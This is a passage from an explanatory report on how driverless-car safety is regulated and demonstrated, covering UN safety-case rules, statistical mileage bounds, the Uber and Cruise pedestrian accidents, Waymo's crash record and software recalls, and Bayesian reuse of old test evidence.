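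Supporting this figure at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, by the formula for clean runs. The US and China together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025. If all of them ran the same software for 12 hours a day, they would reach 30 million hours in about ten months. EU law allows only 1,500 registrations a year for most types of fully automated vehicle, and a fleet of that size would take more than four and a half years. A manufacturer therefore can't demonstrate the figure on the road before launch and has to infer it from other evidence.

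### What the manufacturer has to maintain

The UN rules require a *safety management system*, which is the company's set of procedures for finding hazards, making safety decisions, training staff and learning from incidents. The system covers the vehicle's whole life, and Sandhu and colleagues note that the obligations extend to suppliers and software developers. Auditors check that the procedures exist and that the company follows them. An audit might reveal that nobody has the authority to stop a release, but it can't measure how often the car will crash.

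The manufacturer must also combine simulation, track tests and real-road driving, and show that each test environment is *credible*. Earlier UN guidelines divide a simulator's credibility into five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the assessment. The manufacturer must show credibility separately for each use, because a simulator that is credible for motorway braking may not be credible for encounters with cyclists in the rain.

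After launch, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD. The rules may leave a gap when a car stops itself after a fault. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE interprets the text as not requiring the manufacturer to report a car that stops in an unsafe place, since the text doesn't define an unsafe place. A car that stopped on a railway crossing might then go unreported if no train came.

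Each vehicle must also record safety data. Under a correction to the draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this includes images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The EU's 2022 regulation requires the record to identify the software version too.

The European Commission has studied whether near misses could give earlier warning than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports a test on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. When one crash was compared with one stretch of normal driving, the crash could be correctly identified from the distance to the vehicle ahead about 88% of the time. This is good enough to reveal a trend across a fleet, but most individual alarms would be false because crashes are rare.

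### Yielding to pedestrians at night

Suppose a robotaxi company claims in its safety case that its car yields to pedestrians at night. It first has to state the operational design domain (ODD), such as lit city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h. It also has to define the failure event, which could be the car passing so close that a pedestrian has to stop or step back. The definition of a road user is also unsettled. At a meeting in May, experts discussed a proposal to include animals, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

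The UN rules give no limit for this failure event, so the company has to derive one. Starting from the EU's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it might allot a tenth to pedestrians at night. If the car meets two crossing pedestrians an hour, and one failure to yield in 100 kills someone, the limit is

10⁻⁸ / (2 × 0.01) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter,

or one failure in two million encounters.

Supporting this limit directly would take about six million encounters without a failure. Running them on a track with a dummy, at five minutes each, would take 57 years of continuous testing. Simulating them at the speed and price of the truck study by Warner and colleagues would take about 78,000 machine-hours and cost about $94,000. The company would almost certainly use simulation.

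It could also divide the claim into two parts. Suppose the learned policy brakes too late in one encounter in 10,000, and a separate emergency brake, acting as a runtime shield, fails in one in 200 of those cases. The product is again 5 × 10⁻⁷. About 30,000 encounters without late braking would support the first figure, and 598 cases of late braking in which the emergency brake worked would support the second. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.)

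At one case per 10,000 encounters, collecting 598 real cases of late braking would take about six million encounters. The company reduces the amount of testing only if it stages the cases, for instance by switching off the policy as the car approaches a dummy. As with the insulin limiter, the staged cases then have to resemble the policy's real mistakes, which may involve pedestrians in dark clothing whom the emergency brake can't detect either.

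| Part of the argument | Possible evidence | What an assessor might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The failure event covers the real danger | Hazard analysis and crash records | What about a pedestrian still on the kerb? |
| The policy rarely brakes too late | 30,000 recorded night encounters | How many pedestrians wore dark clothing? |
| The emergency brake catches late braking | 598 staged cases | Do they resemble real late braking? |
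| The simulator is credible | Track runs repeated in simulation | Did any of them include a rare failure? |
| The assumptions hold after launch | Logs and incident reports | Does the car still meet two pedestrians an hour? |

The simulator is the hardest part to defend. If the car brakes at the same distances in 200 track runs as in simulation, the simulator probably represents ordinary encounters well. But the claim depends on the one encounter in 10,000 where the policy brakes late, and 200 track runs have only a 2% chance of including one.

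The assessor can also run *confirmatory tests*. Under the draft guidance, assessors may base scenarios on the claims in the safety case and may test outside the ODD. As with the drone's 20 flights past a tree, 20 clean night crossings would rule out only failure probabilities above 13.9%. But if the company's figure of one in two million were right, the chance of any failure in those 20 runs would be about one in 100,000. A small test can therefore show that a safety case is badly wrong, but passing it doesn't confirm that the safety case is right.

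### Why the rules contain so few pass marks

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. One reason is that conditions on public roads vary so much. Automated parking is simple enough for a list of tests, and the European Commission added such a list in March. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the tests include a small object behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space. The approval authority sets the pass marks. A comparable list for city driving could never be complete, and stopping is not always safe at higher speeds.

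A published test is also easy to train for, because a developer can put every official scenario into the simulator. A safety case has to cover the whole ODD, so the manufacturer must explain why its chosen scenarios are enough.

The main argument for a single number is that anyone can use it to compare systems. A city choosing between two robotaxi companies could understand 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, but would struggle with two 1,000-page safety cases that use different benchmarks. A single number also makes bad results harder to obscure, but it is difficult to verify.

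A safety case can use evidence that a count of deaths leaves out, including near misses, hazard analyses and proofs about individual components. But its value depends on the manufacturer's candor and the assessor's competence, and there are reasons to worry about both. A proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* states that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI for safety-critical functions. In September, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions. The UK has also examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, and lists suppliers withholding information among the risks.

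Mutual recognition makes weak assessment more dangerous. A vehicle that one country approves under the 1958 Agreement can be sold in the other participating countries without further checks, so manufacturers have a reason to apply where assessment is least strict.

Including a failure probability in the safety case would combine some advantages of both approaches, provided the manufacturer also gave the failure event, the operating distribution and the confidence bound. The draft guidance encourages this only in places. For tests with human participants, one proposal in GlobalAutoRegs is that manufacturers explain their sample sizes with calculations. Another, on testing how the system falls back to a safe state, removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

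### Four industry standards

Manufacturers can support parts of a safety case with industry standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller, and requires more rigorous development where the danger is greater. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as when a working camera system fails to recognize a pedestrian in a dark coat. Most mistakes by a learned policy would fall under ISO 21448.

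ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to choose training data and how to argue that a trained model is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, but sets no minimum for how well the product must drive.

### What the rules require of a learned policy

The UN rules contain little that is specific to machine learning. Sandhu and colleagues report that the rules assume the software will not change how it drives in real time by learning in the vehicle, and describe this as a prohibition on self-modifying AI. A policy that the developer trains by reinforcement learning and freezes before sale is therefore acceptable. It has to meet the same requirements as hand-written software, and there are no separate rules for its reward function or training simulator.

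This neutrality avoids tying the rules to today's methods, but some requirements, such as root-cause analysis, are much harder to meet with a neural network. If a car with a hand-written planner hits a pedestrian, engineers can usually trace the decision to a particular rule. In October, Japan asked the drafting group to consider special requirements for *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing manoeuvres. It said it is difficult to see why such a model made a decision, to reproduce that decision, and to find the cause of an accident.

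Whether retrained AI software needs new approval is also contentious. In a 2022 discussion, the carmakers' association OICA supported the view that a new version needs approval if it affects the features that authorities approved (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). But in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities could audit a company's *AI management system*, covering its data, training, testing and changes, instead of reapproving each model update.

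Frequent approvals would be slow and might delay safety fixes, but an audit of the retraining process can't show what the retrained policy will do at a dark crossing. A sensible compromise would be to set the tests and pass marks in advance, as the FDA's change plans do for medical devices, and keep some scenarios hidden from the developers.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, and final drafts of the next amendments to the driving rules are due by January 2029. If Regulation No. 185 takes effect on schedule, assessors may have to judge learned driving policies before either is ready.

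## Driverless cars on the road: accidents, mileage and software updates

A safety case predicts how a car will behave in service. Crash reports and mileage later show how accurate the prediction was, and the UN rules require manufacturers to keep collecting such data. The fullest record comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do, but the company has had trouble with software updates. Crash counts don't explain why a car did the wrong thing, as two older accidents involving Uber and Cruise cars show.

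### Tempe, 2018: a woman walking a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the automated system was driving. The sequence of events below comes from Smart Cities Dive and from *Blind Spot*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

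| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman, but did not predict that she would cross |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Kept changing its label for her, and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 | Planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | Warned the operator that it was slowing down |

The software wrongly kept the car going. It restarted its tracking each time it changed her label, so it lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is plenty of room to stop. Even with 1.2 seconds left, braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 10 miles per hour. But Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these functions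 behaved erratically.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard in the Uber car, and she was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division.

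Hazard analysis could have caught this problem. "A pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk" belongs near the top of any list of hazards for a city car, and it leads directly to a requirement and a cheap test with a dummy. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, gentle braking at 2.2 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop the car in time.

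### San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved after stopping

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and started to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

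Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the accident in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three: the system failed to detect where the woman was, incorrectly identified which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong.

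Better perception or a better requirement might have prevented the dragging. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, and someone evidently treated it as the safe response to a minor collision. Developers who applied the STPA question about unnecessary actions to "pull over" would fairly quickly reach the case where a person is under the car. A suitable requirement would be that after any collision that might involve a person, the car stays where it is until a human has checked. Developers could justify this rule without knowing how often such cases occur.

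Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. It acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. One reason the DMV gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. Cruise then commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report is therefore less informative about what GM knew than about what Cruise did.

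Nobody has shown that a reinforcement learning policy caused either accident. The known faults involved perception, tracking, a disabled brake and a badly chosen response. Researchers at Waymo and elsewhere have trained driving policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, but that doesn't show which method produced the software in any particular robotaxi today. The two Waymo recall filings discussed below don't mention reinforcement learning. The mileage calculations apply whichever training method was used.

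### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the formula for clean runs gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 275 million miles.

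Putting an upper limit on the death rate would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% is harder and would take about 8.8 billion miles.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. The evidence on driverless cars is therefore now strong for injuries but still weak for deaths.

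### What Waymo's mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table are calculated from the reductions in crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the human crash rate is exact and Waymo's crashes are independent.

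| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases where a human driver ran into the back of a robotaxi.

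The human benchmark comes from police reports and covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

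### Is the comparison fair?

A common complaint is that Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, whereas the UN standard is a competent and careful driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing current driving with its own. The average driver is a fair comparison for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether the cars meet the UN standard. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims that comes a little closer to that standard by comparing its cars with recent models, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92% fewer than cars in general.

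Robotaxis often drive empty, with fewer people on board to hurt, as critics also point out, but this probably doesn't explain most of Waymo's reduction in injuries. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large. Time of day is a stronger objection, because crash rates are higher late at night and Waymo can't adjust for this when the data on human mileage are annual averages.

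Waymo calculated these figures itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published an outside check in July, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

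The injury result is very close to Waymo's own. The results for all reportable crashes are more mixed. The crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The cost of the sensors may explain part of the difference, since a light bump that would hardly mark an ordinary car can do enough damage to make the crash reportable.

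No comparable figures exist for other fleets. In the same period, IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but neither company published its driverless mileage, so the counts can't show how safe either fleet was. IIHS says the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a much larger deployment. Requiring every operator to report its miles would clearly improve it.

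### Why deaths are still uncertain

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their test is far from complete because it requires a record without a death, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, there would be about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of zero would be only barely surprising. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

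The reduction in serious injuries is an encouraging sign about deaths, since many of the same kinds of crashes cause both. It would be a poor guide to deaths if driverless cars had a rare kind of failure that was often fatal. Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study can't include crashes that only a driverless car would cause, like the Cruise dragging.

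### The school bus recall

Monitoring can reveal dangerous driving behaviour before it hurts anyone. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children might still have been crossing. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the defect to a software release dated 20 August.

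Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With both in place, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and set the car moving, although neither the feature nor the new predictions were dangerous on their own.

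The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected cars had new software that prioritized staying stopped over getting out of the way. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The response was quick, but a simulated bus-stop test with a fixed pass mark, run on every release, could plausibly have caught the fault sooner.

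The new software didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus. The software fix may have worked as intended, since the error was the remote assistant's, but a child in the road would be in the same danger either way.

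On 9 November 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. That could be a real improvement, although citations don't capture every violation and schools are closed for much of the summer.

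### Closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says that some cars failed to recognise the zone and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and resumed on 25 June.

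Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November, Waymo released an update meant to reduce exposure to such lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars drove into a construction closure. California banned Waymo from its freeways effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo paused freeway trips everywhere else.

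Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed lanes and has no final remedy yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways. In safety-case terms, it has narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), which is a sound response when a developer can't show that a fix works.

None of the 11 incidents from October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they do not affect the injury statistics, which exclude freeways anyway. A reader could not detect the problem from the 82% reduction alone.

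The 13 events in spring also fell on only three dates, and on one of those days seven cars entered the same kind of closure in the Bay Area. Every car runs the same software, so a confusing row of cones can cause errors in one car after another, and the 13 events are far from independent.

### What an update does to the record

Waymo's cars drove the 271.3 million miles on many versions of the software. Each mile tests only the version in use at the time, so the total is not, strictly speaking, a test of the current software. For example, Waymo had already passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but none of those miles tested the August release, which introduced the school bus defect.

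Waymo pools data from its software versions because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. It also notes that recent versions account for a growing share of the miles; about 63% date from after July 2025. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge whether the service has been safer than human driving so far, but it can't establish that the next release will be safer too.

If each software version were judged only on its own mileage, the August release would have had at most about 16 million miles of evidence, because it was in wide use for about eight weeks and the fleet drove roughly two million miles a week. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound on its death rate would have been 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. The mileage would have been just enough to show that the release had a lower serious-injury rate than human drivers, provided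 there were no serious injuries at all, but by then its replacement was already in the cars.

Companies therefore rely on tests before release. Waymo says it checks every new version against acceptance criteria, then uses the road record to see whether those checks can be trusted. Accelerated simulation can compare two versions on the same dangerous scenes, and a predetermined change control plan would set the pass mark in advance. Neither makes miles driven on the old software count as trials of the new version. Those miles are surely some evidence about the new version, but it is hard to say how much.

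### Giving old evidence a weight

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is one way to calculate the probability that a car's failure rate is within a set limit. It treats the failure rate as uncertain, starts with a *prior* distribution that expresses what people believed before the test, and updates it with the results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) contrasts this with the RAND approach, in which the 95% confidence level describes the test and not the particular car.

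Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a self-driving car. An engineer might be willing to say "I am 90% sure the rate is below this value", but infinitely many distributions fit that statement. The method explained in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Let p be the limit to demonstrate, ε a stricter value, and θ the engineer's belief that the true rate is at most ε. After n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. A car with failure rate x completes n clean miles with probability e^(−xn), so the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

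θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

For crashes with serious injuries, the human rate of 0.21 per million miles serves as p. Waymo's three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper 95% bound of 0.029 per million, which serves as ε. If the engineers treat that bound as a 95% belief about the old software, and are also 95% sure that the update has made nothing worse, they can be at least 90% sure that the new version's rate is below 0.029, so θ is 0.9. Setting the expression to 95% and solving gives n = 4.1 million miles, compared with 14 million without this prior confidence.

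Using the old version's record as evidence for the new one relies on the assumption that the new version is no worse, and somebody has to state and defend a probability for that assumption. If the engineers were only 70% sure, θ would fall to 0.65 and the requirement would rise to 13 million miles, so the old record would save almost no test miles. The August 2025 release is a reason to be cautious about assuming 95% confidence. Its developers presumably thought it was an improvement, and in most respects it may have been.

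The new miles provide only limited evidence of safety, because a version exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 42% chance of completing 4.1 million miles without a serious injury. Most of the final 95% comes from the prior, which is fine if the prior is good. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is right that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount, but that confidence still has to be justified.

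The real calculation is harder for two reasons. First, after a failure, the least favourable prior can be one in which the engineer believed the car was perfect, which the failure disproves. The calculation then needs another assumption, such as a limit on how good the car could be. Second, the formula treats miles as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be correlated, and finds that failures in a row call for more further testing than the same number spread out. This finding is directly relevant to the case of seven cars in one construction zone.

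To use the method for deaths, an assessor would have to take a lot on trust. An engineer who was 90% sure that a new version's death rate was a tenth of the human rate would need 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the version was no worse than human drivers. But supporting that prior by mileage alone, at 95% confidence, would take 2.7 billion miles without a death, ten times what Waymo has driven, so the belief would have to rest on the injury record, simulation and the design of the car. An engineer who was only 50% sure would need 300 million miles without a death, more than Kalra and Paddock require with no prior.
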